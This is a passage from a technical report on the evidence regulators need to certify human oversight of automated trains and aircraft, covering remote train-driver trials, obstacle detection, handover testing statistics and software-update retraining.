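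The results were much better in the yard, where the speed limit is 20 kilometres per hour. The train made at least ten runs towards a mannequin, and the team reported no missed obstacles. However, ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The mannequin was also adult-sized and wore a reflective vest, which makes sense for a yard, where most people on the track are staff, but makes the results weak evidence of how well the train would detect a child in a dark coat.

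#### Supervising the automation from Utrecht

NS and CAF also tried an arrangement in which the remote driver has to react while the train is moving. *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the train drove itself at GoA2 while the driver watched the line from Utrecht instead of the cab and took over if needed. Pulling the brake lever disconnected the automation immediately.

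Braking worked well. One remote driver stopped the train at a red signal because the automation had not begun to brake. But the drivers were reluctant to supervise the train remotely when it ran close to its limits, such as near the maximum permitted speed on slippery rails, because the delay in the link left them less time to act.

At full speed, the driver usually could not correct a signal reading in time. The train's cameras read the lineside signals, and the driver had to confirm or correct any reading the software was unsure of. On average, the software could read a signal reliably only from 30 to 40 metres away, a distance a train at 125 kilometres per hour covers in about one second. In that time the driver had to compare the reading with the video, enter the colour and number, say whether either was flashing, and press a key to confirm. An applicant could not claim operator credit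 for this task until the cameras could read signals from further away.

Only two remote drivers took part, both familiar with the equipment. They felt little difference between driving remotely and supervising remotely, but one admitted to being more easily distracted when supervising because there was less to do. This is only a hint, though it agrees with what Balfe and colleagues observed in signallers, who became more passive when the automation did more. The two drivers had also come to trust the automation's late braking because it had always worked. That trust could delay an intervention if the braking fails, but the tests did not examine this.

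### The freight locomotives on the Betuwe line

The other Dutch trial uses freight trains on the Betuwe line, which runs from the port of Rotterdam towards the German border. ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, chose the line as a controlled environment. The line carries only freight, has no level crossings and uses the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends speed limits and permission to proceed directly to the cab. According to *Successful trial with self-driving locomotive on Dutch Betuweroute*, a driver supervised the train in an earlier trial of automatic driving on the line.

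The freight operator DB Cargo leads the current project, ATO-Cargo. Railway Gazette reported that its one-year trial began in October 2025, with €18.9 million from the German transport ministry. Two modified Siemens locomotives pull wagons loaded with weights instead of commercial cargo. The equipment has to allow for very different trains. DB Cargo's *Automated train operation for rail freight transport in Europe in trial operation* lists loads from heavy bulk freight to partly filled tank wagons, running among regular traffic. A heavy train responds more slowly to the brakes than a Sprinter, and a remote driver cannot feel the wagons pushing from behind.

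If the automation fails, a person at a workstation in the Kijfhoek yard near Rotterdam takes over. DLR's *ATO-Cargo* lists this person's tasks as monitoring, diagnosis, remote control and clearing faults. The roughly 50 use cases in the trial plan cover the main line and the yard, normal and disrupted operation, and four modes: manual driving, GoA2, GoA4 and remote driving (Brandenburger, Petersen and Quante, in *Human Factors Contributions Along System Development Phases*).

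This plan includes the disrupted operation that the Hengelo trial left out, so it should produce better evidence about the remote driver. The published accounts by these partners describe the design but not the results, such as how often anyone intervened or whether the remote drivers coped.

A safety driver is in the cab in every mode, which is necessary for safety but affects what the trial can prove. The remote driver knows that someone on the locomotive will catch a mistake, and may relax or take risks that would be dangerous without a safety driver. The evaluators could partly correct for this by recording each time the safety driver acted first and asking what would have happened otherwise. Running each of the fifty use cases once or twice would show that the procedures work, but not how often people get them wrong.

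### Two methods for designing the remote driver's job

In France, Quentin Gadmer, Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and Philippe Richard studied remote driving using human-machine cooperation, a framework that treats the person and the machine as two agents working on the same task. Each agent has know-how, the ability to do the task by gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each also needs know-how-to-cooperate, which includes following what the other is doing and detecting and settling conflicts between their intentions. The information they both need goes into a common work space, such as a shared display.

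This is close to interaction-centred design in Hou's sense, though the framework has its own vocabulary and history. For a remote driver, the designer would ask of each function who can perform it, what that agent needs from the other, and how the two might interfere with each other. The example below applies these questions to a train that stops because it can no longer determine its position.

| Question | Train | Remote driver |
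|---|---|---|
| What can this agent do alone? | Detect that its position is invalid, brake and stay put | Read signals and landmarks on the video, and talk to the signaller |
| What does it need from the other? | A clear command to switch to manual driving | The reason for the stop and the last valid position |
| How might the two conflict? | It recovers its position and is ready to drive off | The driver has already started to move the train |

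The Dutch design already prevents the conflict in the last row, because the train cannot drive itself while somebody has manual control. For a safety case, the method mainly produces a list of exchanges like these, each of which an engineer can turn into a requirement and test. It could also have exposed the problem with correcting signals before anyone drove a train. Once a designer writes down that the driver needs the reading in time to correct it, dividing distance by speed shows that the driver has only one second. The method cannot by itself measure how well real drivers do their part.

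DLR, the German Aerospace Center, took a different approach in ATO-Cargo, where Brandenburger and colleagues attached human factors work to the phases of the EN 50126 development process. DLR calls this approach user-oriented, so it belongs mainly with human-centred design. The table groups DLR's activities roughly by phase, and its right-hand column traces one invented hazard through them.

| Phase | DLR's human factors work | What it might add to the safety case |
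|---|---|---|
| Defining the system | Task analyses and operating procedures | The steps a driver follows to connect to a stopped train |
| Analysing risks | A search for human factors hazards | The driver connects to the wrong train and moves it |
| Setting requirements | Human factors requirements for the call for tenders | The desk must always show which train is connected |
| Designing | Repeated user tests with clickable mock-ups, then simulated workstations | How many drivers notice that they have the wrong train |
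| Trial and validation | Training material and an evaluation of the real operation | Whether drivers still notice with real trains and real interruptions |

This method's strength is that it links each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a test. An assessor working through the EN 50126 documents will find the human factors evidence alongside the evidence about brakes. Reflecting on the project, Brandenburger says it is essential to define the required activities in advance and give every party human factors responsibilities rooted at the commercial level. This advice is practical because a supplier working for a fixed price has little reason to redesign a desk after a bad user test unless the contract requires it.

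However, following the phases doesn't guarantee a good list of hazards. If the team never thinks of the train recovering its position while the driver is moving it, no later test will cover that case. Human-machine cooperation is better at finding such cases than DLR's method, which is better at making sure that somebody deals with them. A project could use human-machine cooperation to fill in the risk analysis in DLR's method, and for a remote driver that would probably be the strongest combination.

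### The Europe's Rail assessment of human factors

The largest recent European review of the subject is Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, written for the same research programme as the Hengelo trial. It deals mainly with GoA2, where a driver remains in the cab, so its findings apply only partly to remote driving. It combines several kinds of evidence:

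- a literature review and expert advice on how human factors risks affect the business case for automation
- an analysis of train drivers' and onboard staff's tasks on the Swedish Iron Ore Line
- a human-in-the-loop simulation in the Netherlands with train drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers
- a survey of 519 European passengers

According to the Swedish task analysis, a driver at GoA2 mostly monitors, which increases the risk of boredom, fatigue, too little work and loss of skill. This was a desk study, so it identifies risks but does not measure how much attention drivers lose.

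In the simulation, workload rose for the traffic and network controllers because the information from the automatic trains did not fit the existing traffic management system and its procedures. A manufacturer that measured only the driver's workload would have missed this. The problem could be worse with a remote driver, who needs answers from the same controllers just when a stopped train is disrupting their traffic. Tests of a remote driver's desk should therefore include a controller who is busy with other trains, and measure both people's workload.

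Surveyed passengers strongly accepted GoA2 and GoA3 but were much less willing to accept GoA4. They worried about safety, the absence of staff, reliability and cyber-attacks. The survey suggests that an attendant aboard, as at GoA3, reassures people, though it cannot show whether a train is safe or how passengers would behave on one. An attendant can also do things that a remote driver cannot.

Dressler and colleagues strongly recommend tracking organisational and human readiness levels alongside technology readiness levels, as the HUCAN project does for air traffic control. Braakman and colleagues rate the core functions in the Hengelo trial at about technology readiness level 6, meaning that the team had demonstrated them in a realistic environment. The related tests of remote supervision, which were openly exploratory, used two experienced drivers and no human factors experts. An authority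 that looked only at the technology level would therefore overestimate how ready the whole arrangement was.

### Training and licensing remote drivers

Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) describes a short three-phase course that NS designed for the Dutch tests. Trainees first received a written briefing. A trainer then gave them spoken instruction, and finally coached them through three runs of remote driving. Feedback showed that they picked up the basic skills quickly but still had difficulties, for example with situational awareness.

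If those runs took as long as the ones at GoA4, about 9 to 13 minutes, the practical part was roughly half an hour of driving. This was enough for a trial in which every trainee could already drive a train and a safety driver was aboard. Europe's Rail's *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) records 92 remotely driven runs, mostly to move trains to and from sidings, which the remote drivers who had taken the course helped to complete. Half an hour of practice would not be enough for a driver in reserve, who may be called only when something has already failed.

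Two other studies used drivers who had more to learn. NS brought in regular train drivers with no experience of remote driving for test days of four to six hours, according to Europe's Rail's *R2DATO WP38 Presentation Young Spoorcongres 2026* (2026). The drivers trained, practised basic tasks and then moved on to special procedures, while researchers used questionnaires, observation and eye tracking. In Zurich, 24 Swiss engine drivers of different ages controlled a shunting locomotive from 8 kilometres away in early 2024, according to Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026). The Swiss trial was mainly about shunting efficiency, but a group of that size is much better than two volunteers for showing how widely drivers differ.

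The content of the course should depend on how the job is organised. Naumann and Dreßler warn that if automation works well, a remote operator who only watches it will find the work monotonous, which would harm performance, skills and health. They propose an on-call job, in which operators do other railway work until an alarm calls them to a train. This should reduce boredom, but the operator then starts with no knowledge of the train. Because the train is stationary, the operator will usually have a few minutes, and training could teach a fixed routine for this time: identify the train, establish why it stopped, check the line on video, and agree the next move with the signaller. Sharing one operator among many trains would create the same queues as with drone fleets.

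They also describe a role for GoA3 called "train attendant plus", an attendant with extra training who can drive the train from a tablet after a fault. DLR and the Technical University of Berlin tested the tablet on a model railway, a test track and a public line. They found it workable, especially with staff still aboard. Having an attendant who can look under the train and calm the passengers removes several of the hardest problems in the GoA4 safety case, but the operator has to pay for the attendant.

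Licensing is less settled than training. Under EU law, a train driver needs a licence and a certificate for the particular trains and lines involved. The Dutch trials met these requirements by using qualified drivers certified for the train and route. Using such drivers would also be a cautious way to start a permanent service, because they already know the signals, the rules and how a train brakes. But a driver who works only remotely will gradually lose the feel of the cab, and a later generation may never have had it. DLR is still working out what education remote operators need. Their licence should require regular practice with failures, since a driver on call might go for weeks without a real one.

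### What existing standards can certify

Authorities already know how to approve much of the equipment in an autonomous train. Braband's *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* describes automatic driving at GoA2 as the state of the art, with several approved systems in service, including on Hamburg's suburban railway. The European operational scenarios for validating automatic train operation cover only GoA1 and GoA2 (ERA, the EU's railway agency, 2024), so applicants have much less to rely on at higher grades.

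| Part of the train | What an applicant can use today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Established European and national specifications | Little, if the new equipment leaves it unchanged |
| Automatic driving to a timetable | European specifications up to GoA2 | Agreed rules for driving with nobody in the cab |
| Automatic coupling, cab changes and other driver's tasks | Draft specifications from research projects | A settled standard that works between manufacturers |
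| Remote driver's desk and data link | The EN 50126 process and human factors trials | A similar approved system to compare it with |
| Learned obstacle detection | Trials in limited conditions | An accepted way to show that it is good enough |

NS and CAF connected the automation to the onboard ETCS computer through adapters because their test permits did not allow them to modify the computer itself. This is also a sound approach for certification, because an approved system continues to limit the train's speed whatever the new software does. But ETCS does not detect a person or a lorry on the track, so it cannot compensate for a failure of obstacle detection.

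Braband expects many hazards of automatic driving to need an explicit risk estimate, one of the three routes in the EU's common safety method, because neither rules nor reference systems exist for these hazards. That estimate is very hard to make for obstacle detection.

#### Why learned obstacle detection is difficult

As with AI assistants for pilots and controllers, engineers cannot trace a neural network's outputs back to written requirements. The objects a network can detect depend on the examples it learned from. CAF's network learned from 8,835 images to recognise people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops, classes the team chose from what appeared in its recordings. A fallen tree, a cow or a rock belongs to none of these classes, so an assessor would have to ask what the train does when it meets one.

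Testing cannot easily make up for this. Suppose a person is on the track in front of an automatic train once in 10,000 operating hours, and the authority applies the EU design target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents that kill a few people. The detector could then miss no more than one person in 1,000 (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴). The Hengelo team had at least ten encounters, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets this limit would take about 3,000 separate encounters without a miss, in conditions that represent the railway's real weather, light and people.

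The team checked the network against 600 images recorded on the same train during the same tests. The cameras take ten pictures a second, so 600 images could come from a minute of video and show only a few separate encounters. A network that recognises a person in one picture will probably recognise the same person in the next. The network missed some distant people and vehicles, and some in crowds. An assessor would want images from other places and seasons, collected by somebody other than the developer.

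A second detector that works differently would help. In stationary tests, CAF also found obstacles by grouping lidar points without machine learning, a method that is easier to analyse and does not depend on a list of object classes. If two detectors each missed one person in 32 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same person about once in 1,000 encounters. About 100 encounters without a miss would support the one-in-32 figure for each detector. However, fog could make both fail at once, so the applicant would have to test for shared causes of failure and stop or slow the trains when the weather makes them likely.

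The remote driver is a limited safeguard here. At speed, there is no time to consult the driver. After a stop, the driver can check the video to decide whether the obstacle is real, but the same darkness or dirt may affect both the video and the detector's cameras. Most alarms may also be false. In the trial, people standing safely behind the platform line and trains on the next track in a curve both set off the system. A driver who dismisses dozens of false alarms a week could well dismiss an alarm for a real person by mistake, so the applicant should measure how often drivers make this mistake when real obstacles are rare.

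It is also unclear how good the detector has to be. As on a metro, a human driver cannot save everyone who steps in front of a train, but a driver who sees a stalled car half a kilometre away can brake and hit it at a much lower speed, and one who notices a tree on the opposite track can warn the next train. A manufacturer could argue that an automatic train on a fast, fenced line needs no obstacle detection to match a driver, but only by ignoring these last two cases.

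*Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) reported in September that Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners had shown GoA4 to be technically possible on ordinary main-line track. The case for approving it is much easier to make in a yard, where a train at 20 kilometres per hour can stop in 20 metres and most of the people on the track wear reflective vests. An authority could approve slow, empty movements first and use them to record the thousands of encounters that nobody yet has, though these would not show what a camera can detect from a train at 125 kilometres per hour.

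## Where the two approaches require different evidence

In each of the seven cases, from MCAS to the remote train driver, an authority has to judge a claim about what a person will do.

| Case | Who can take control | What the safety case claims about that person | Training | Evidence given | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The pilots, with the trim and cutout switches | They will correct a false activation within about four seconds | A computer course that left MCAS out | Simulator trials of a moving stabiliser | Trials with ordinary crews, the faulty sensor and all its alarms |
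| Canadian drone control station | The crew, or a crew at a second station | They know who has control and can intervene | Left to other approvals | Expert opinions of a decision aid; a proposed set of equipment checks | Handover trials and error counts |
| Pilotless aircraft | A remote crew, within limits set by the aircraft | They will make sound decisions, but need not react quickly | Left mostly to the operator | Aircraft and data-link tests; flights in service | Published trials of one person helping several aircraft |
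| Airliners with one pilot | The lone pilot, then a colleague who has just woken | The pilot can cope alone until the colleague is fit | Briefings and simulator practice in handovers | Simulator trials with 14 crews | A substitute for the second pilot's checks; a comparison with normal crews |
| AI assistants | The pilot or controller; some tasks can move either way | They will notice and reject bad advice | Courses adapted to the AI; no new licence | Research methods and prototypes | Agreed measures; rates at which people catch rare errors |
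| Metro trains | A driver in the cab, or a control room | They will intervene correctly and in time | A course in automatic operation for drivers | Counts of overruns and passed red signals | Tests of whether drivers can follow the intervention rule; response times in a busy control room |
| Main-line trains | A remote driver, usually after the train stops | The driver will restart the train only when it is safe | A briefing, instruction and three practice runs | Automatic runs without staged faults | How often remote drivers mishandle a handover |

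The gaps in the last column are similar because most of the trials covered routine work or a single fault, while the safety case depended on what people would do when several things changed at once. A thorough team could have filled many of these gaps with either approach. The choice between human-centred and interaction-centred design starts to matter when the division of work between person and machine can change.

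### When functions are fixed

The two approaches require much the same evidence for a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is flying towards terrain. The division of work is fixed, with the equipment giving the warning and the pilot doing the flying. A team using human-centred design would test whether representative pilots hear the alarm, understand it and pull up in time. A team using interaction-centred design would specify one message from machine to pilot, with a deadline, and then run similar trials. Both would count false alarms. The teams would write different documents, but an authority would have little reason to prefer one set of results.

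The labels are also a poor guide to what a team has done. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects on the safety of robots and AI, in fields from farming to space. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method for studying the whole work system. Another, on drivers taking over from automated cars, involved users in its evaluation and called its framework human-centred, but Preston and colleagues did not think it met their definition of the term. Their definition covers the interactions between people, technology and organisations, which is most of what Hou asks for under the name of interaction-centred design.

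Functions fixed on paper may still shift in use. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the European aviation project SafeTeam, warns of the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. That belief proved wrong when British signallers used safety reminders to control their automatic route setting. An applicant who claims that functions are fixed should watch people use the system for long enough to confirm it.

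A fairly light analysis may be enough for a system that passes this check. SafeTeam offers one for teams without human factors specialists, aiming for 80 per cent of the results at 20 per cent of the cost. The team describes the existing work, divides the functions between person and machine, and then looks for risks in the proposed division. This level of analysis is reasonable for a warning system, but probably not for an emergency handover.

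Functions that change add to this work but don't replace any of it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) looks for failures that arise where a person's and a machine's decisions affect each other, and presents this analysis as a supplement to established human factors and system safety methods. Similarly, an applicant whose system meets any of the four conditions discussed next still needs the ordinary evidence about displays, workload and reliability.

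### Control moves during operation

If control can pass from one party to another, the applicant has to claim that only one party controls each function at any moment and that the person who receives control knows enough to use it. The vehicle must also stay safe if that person does nothing.

The evidence starts with a list of every event that can cause a transfer of control, what the operator will see, and what the machine will keep doing. Evaluators then start transfers at bad moments, such as while the operator is on the radio or after a display has frozen. They should time the first correct action, because an operator can take hold of the controls long before understanding the situation. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before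 taking over. A train at 125 kilometres per hour covers more than 900 metres in that time. Train drivers and pilots may be quicker than motorists, but an applicant would need to measure this.

Supporters of human-centred design can reply that all this is ordinary good practice, and they are largely right. Billings wanted pilots to be informed and able to monitor the automation, and a competent team would include handovers in its user trials. An authority could require those trials without mentioning interaction-centred design. But user trials cover only the situations that somebody has thought of, as with the 737 MAX, so an authority should ask for the list of transfers and the analysis behind it, whatever the applicant calls its method.

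#### How many handovers a test would need

Suppose an automatic train hands control to a driver once per 1,000 operating hours, and the authority wants harmful mishandling to happen less than once in 10 million hours. The train will hand over control 10,000 times in those 10 million hours, so harmful mishandling must occur in fewer than one handover in 10,000.

If the true rate of mishandling is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so an applicant needs about 3/p trials without a failure to reject that rate with 95 per cent confidence. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, testing alone would take about 30,000 handovers without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one driver fails.

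At 20 minutes each, 30,000 trials would occupy a simulator for 10,000 hours. The trials would also have to be independent, but thirty drivers who did 1,000 each would soon learn what to expect. Collecting the same number of handovers in service would take 60 years with a fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, because the fleet would produce only 500 handovers a year.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that complete testing may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation. Handover tests cannot be automated, because each trial needs a real driver.

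### The machine adapts to the operator

With adaptive automation, the applicant also has to claim that the machine judges the operator's state well enough and that a wrong judgement does no serious harm. Supporting these claims requires trials of the operator monitor, the adaptation and the operator together, because measuring the monitor's accuracy is not enough. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) argue in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that an AI component is not safe or unsafe by itself, because its effect depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it.

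If the train has four modes for helping its driver, and the driver may be alert, tired or overloaded, there are twelve combinations of mode and driver state. Testing each one to the same standard would take 360,000 trials. Some combinations should occur only when the system has misclassified the driver's state, such as when an alert driver receives the help meant for a tired one. Evaluators would have to create those combinations deliberately.

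The authority's limit applies to all handovers together, so 30,000 trials are enough, without twelve separate tests, if the combinations occur in the trials as often as they will in service. The applicant must then know how often each combination will occur, and the adaptation may itself change that, for example by letting tired drivers carry on for longer.

The combined result can also hide a dangerous combination. A combination that accounts for 1 per cent of handovers would appear only 300 times in 30,000 trials. Even if drivers handled all 300 correctly, their true failure rate in that combination could be as high as 1 in 100. That rate might satisfy a limit for the whole railway, but it would be hard to defend to passengers on the night trains where the combination mostly occurs.

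Applicants have few established methods to draw on. Stroeve and colleagues describe a framework from the HUCAN project, but it excludes adaptive AI.

A designer can avoid some of the problem by letting the operator adjust the machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes research on scheduling military transport. The machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. With this design, the applicant does not have to defend an estimate of anyone's mental state. But adaptive automation should help most when the operator is overloaded, and an overloaded operator may have no time to adjust anything.

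### One person supervises several vehicles

For a supervisor, the claim has to cover the whole group of vehicles. Each must get help before its longest safe wait runs out, even when a storm or network failure makes many request help at once. The supervision calculation for drone fleets showed that average workload can look manageable even when the queue on a bad day is far too long.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises standard models of automation for assuming one person and one machine. It draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, where ten people did the work and none of them individually determined the ship's progress. The same is true of a control room. With three supervisors and 20 trains, there are 60 pairs of a supervisor and a train, and three pairs of supervisors. A fault can arise in any of these pairs, for instance when two supervisors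 each assume the other has answered a call.

The evidence should therefore come from trials of the whole control room, including the signallers and technicians the supervisors depend on. One supervisor should pass a train to another during a trial, and evaluators should record the longest wait as well as the average. They should not test only the most experienced staff, because that would probably make the job look easier than it is. In research on remote ship monitoring that Saghafian and colleagues review, skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms.

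A harder problem for this approach is that real teams improvise. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that crews on US aircraft carriers move from a formal hierarchy to informal arrangements as circumstances change. In a study of firefighters, most interviewees reported breaking standard procedures to achieve the wider aims of their work. An authority can't approve an improvised arrangement in advance, and a rule against improvising could make the control room less safe.

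It is probably best to certify the limits within which people may improvise. A control room could let any qualified supervisor answer any call, provided that only one desk at a time can command a train and nobody restarts a train without checking the line. Engineers can build the first limit into the equipment and test it, but the second depends on people, so it needs trials that put them under pressure. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* similarly recommends designing for people who adapt within stated constraints, but its example is a hypothetical ambulance service and it offers no measurements.

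### The software changes after approval

After an update, the applicant has to show how much of the old evidence still applies and whether the operator's habits still suit the machine.

An applicant can't rely on a general trend of improvement, because a new version may be worse than the last. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore calls for some road testing of each new version of an autonomous vehicle's software. The amount of testing depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

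*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates this for self-driving cars using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets the engineers' target. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

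To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars kill no more often per mile than human drivers do, a company using conventional statistics would need 275 million miles without a death. Under the conservative method, 69 million are enough if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, the company would need 476 million, so the conservative method requires more evidence than the conventional one when the starting belief is weak.

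For the train, the same formulas give about 7,500 trials if the assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that drivers mishandle no more than one handover in a million. Suppose drivers complete those trials without a failure and the manufacturer then updates the software.

| Assessor's confidence that handovers are no less safe with the update | Further trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
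| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 2,100 |
| 80% | About 19,000 |

With 80 per cent confidence, the update needs more trials than the original version did, because the assessor had a strong belief about the original's failure rate but has only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox for cars.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of keeping either all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario replaces less summer testing than the one before. The car does not change, and they leave the combination of new software and new surroundings to future work, so an applicant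 could not apply this ratio to a software update.

"No worse" must also apply to the operator and machine together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which an update made the AI more accurate but the team of person and AI performed worse. In an invented example, an obstacle detector makes ten mistakes a month, all in snow, and remote drivers who know this catch nine of them. An update reduces the total to six, two in snow and four in clear weather. The drivers still catch nearly all those in snow but have stopped checking in clear weather, so about four mistakes a month now get past them instead of one.

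Manufacturers can fairly object that extensive testing would delay updates that fix dangerous faults. If Washington's Metro had needed thousands of driver trials before it could correct the software on its 7000-series trains, more trains would have overrun platforms in the meantime. The authority should therefore require evidence in proportion to the change. If an analysis shows that an update alters nothing the operator sees, does or relies on, the authority can accept the existing evidence about people.

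EASA's proposed AI rules would at least provide an opportunity for this analysis. The agency told Halldale that updates would be made through controlled, documented changes.

### What can replace the testing

Applicants are unlikely to run 30,000 driver trials, so the safety case for the train has to rely partly on other types of evidence. Each type depends on an assumption that the authority should check.

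| Substitute | What it does in the train example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | If the train stops safely after 99 of every 100 mishandled handovers, drivers may mishandle 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 | The fault that caused the handover has not also disabled the stop |
| Time margin | Drivers who usually need 30 seconds get five minutes | A driver who has not acted yet will still act correctly, and the train can safely wait |
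| Models and earlier evidence | Strong earlier evidence cuts the trials to about 7,500; weak evidence raises them to about 52,000 | The evidence is about the way real drivers behave |
| Limits on adaptation | Keeping the train in one mode during a handover cuts the combinations from twelve to three | Drivers can manage without the other modes |
| Monitoring in service | A fleet of 100 trains adds about 500 handovers a year | Early failures cause little harm, and staff notice and record them |

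#### Safe stop and time margins

A safe stop reduces testing the most. An applicant could support each of the two figures of 1 in 100 with about 300 trials, or 600 in total, although confidence that both are right would be closer to 90 per cent than 95. Tests of the stop should use the faults that cause handovers. For example, if a train hands over because it has lost its position, it may also be unable to avoid stopping on a bridge. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers may be able to build safe-stop equipment without machine learning, which would let them verify it by conventional methods. For an aircraft, the nearest equivalent is an automatic landing, which itself needs much more evidence.

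A time margin protects only against slow responses. If 100 drivers in trials all take over within 30 seconds, a five-minute limit seems to leave ample time, but those trials could not rule out that up to 3 per cent of drivers would miss the call altogether or do the wrong thing however long they had.

#### Models and earlier evidence

A computer model is probably best used to find the most dangerous combinations, so that evaluators can test those in their few hundred trials with real drivers. However, a sample weighted towards hard cases does not directly give the failure rate in ordinary service.

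An assessor should be sceptical of a high starting confidence in drivers, because records to support a mishandling rate of one in a million would be hard to find. A well-tested safe stop is a more plausible basis for confidence, because it reduces harmful outcomes even when drivers make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also show that if the assessor starts only with some confidence that the system meets a target, no amount of failure-free testing will support a claim that it is better than the target.

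#### Limits on adaptation

Fixing the train's mode during handovers would reduce the combinations from twelve to three. Testing each separately would then take 90,000 trials instead of 360,000. That is still far too many, so fixing the mode is useful mainly alongside a safe stop. If 1 mishandled handover in 100 is acceptable, three combinations take about 900 trials, compared with 3,600 for twelve. The applicant should also test what happens if the train changes mode just before the handover, when the driver may still be adjusting to the new mode.

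#### Monitoring in service

Even if all 500 handovers in the first year go well, the rate of mishandling could be as high as 0.6 per cent, 60 times the limit. An authority can accept this uncertainty only if the early operation limits the harm, for instance with slow trains or an attendant aboard.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether an automated car should intervene to avoid danger. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They found that counting both kinds of failure together can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking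 was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

Railways face a similar problem with handovers. If the log records only that no accident followed, a driver who restarted without looking, on a line that happened to be clear, would count as a success. The log should show what information the driver had, what the driver checked and how long this took. A fall in the number of handovers is not enough evidence of safety either, because a driver who takes over less often may also do it less well. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on this kind of trend in self-driving cars.

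### Training for a procedure or with the machine

A fixed procedure, such as Washington's rule for driving by hand past track workers, tells an operator what to do at a known point. An examiner can quickly check that a driver knows the procedure, and the training stays valid as long as the machine behaves the same way. The procedure helps much less when something happens that its writers did not expect.

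An employer can also train operators and machine together. Operators practise with the software version they will use in service, including its delays and typical mistakes. The instructor learns what each operator misses, and engineers learn which handovers come too late or with too little information. Engineers can then change the machine as well as the course.

This kind of training costs more, and its results apply only to that version. None of the trials in the seven cases compared the two kinds directly, so the choice has to depend on how the system works. A fixed procedure is probably enough when functions are never reassigned, or when a train has stopped and the driver has several minutes. Operators need practice with the real software when they take over a moving vehicle, when the machine adapts to them, or when they have to recognise its mistakes. Supervisors of several vehicles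 also need to practise as a team, because training alone gives them no practice in agreeing who will answer a call.

Training for an adaptive machine should include wrong adaptations, so that operators learn to recognise them and take back any task the machine has removed. If the machine adjusts itself to individual operators, the applicant must also show what happens when a colleague who trained with different settings takes over the desk.

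### When a software change should trigger retraining

Operators should retrain when an update changes something they use to decide or act. The size of the update is a poor guide, because a one-line change to a handover threshold can matter more to a driver than thousands of lines of new code in the heating controls.

| Change | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| No effect on anything the operator sees, does or relies on | No training, with an analysis to support this |
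| New wording or layout on a display | A briefing, and a check that people can find what they need |
| A retrained model that makes different mistakes | Simulator practice with the new mistakes |
| A new trigger for handovers, or less time to respond | Practice and a test before using the new version in service |
| Different behaviour when the operator does nothing | Practice and a test before using the new version in service |

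Someone also has to assess the combined effect of small changes, which Boeing did not do for the 737 MAX. Frequent software updates make the same problem more likely, because each one may need only a briefing, while a year's worth can change the machine substantially. An authority could set regular dates for comparing the current version with the one operators last trained on.

The applicant can test doubtful cases in a simulator. Operators who know only the old version would use the new one, without a briefing, in situations where the two differ. If they make more harmful mistakes than they did with the old version, the operators need retraining or the update needs a redesign. A small trial will detect only a large increase in such mistakes, so the analysis still has to identify the differences that matter.

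Developers can also reduce the need to retrain users. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* describes a way to train a new model to be more compatible with what users have learned from the old one. On three datasets, this method produced more compatible updates while keeping accuracy high. The experiments on team performance used an abstract game, chosen so that participants would have no experience of it. They therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how large it would be for pilots or drivers with years of practice.

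If a railway updates its trains one by one, a remote driver may work with the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. The desk should then show which version each train is running, and the driver should practise switching between them. Alternatively, the railway can install the new version on every train but leave it inactive until enough drivers have qualified, unless the old version has a fault that is more dangerous than drivers confusing the two versions.

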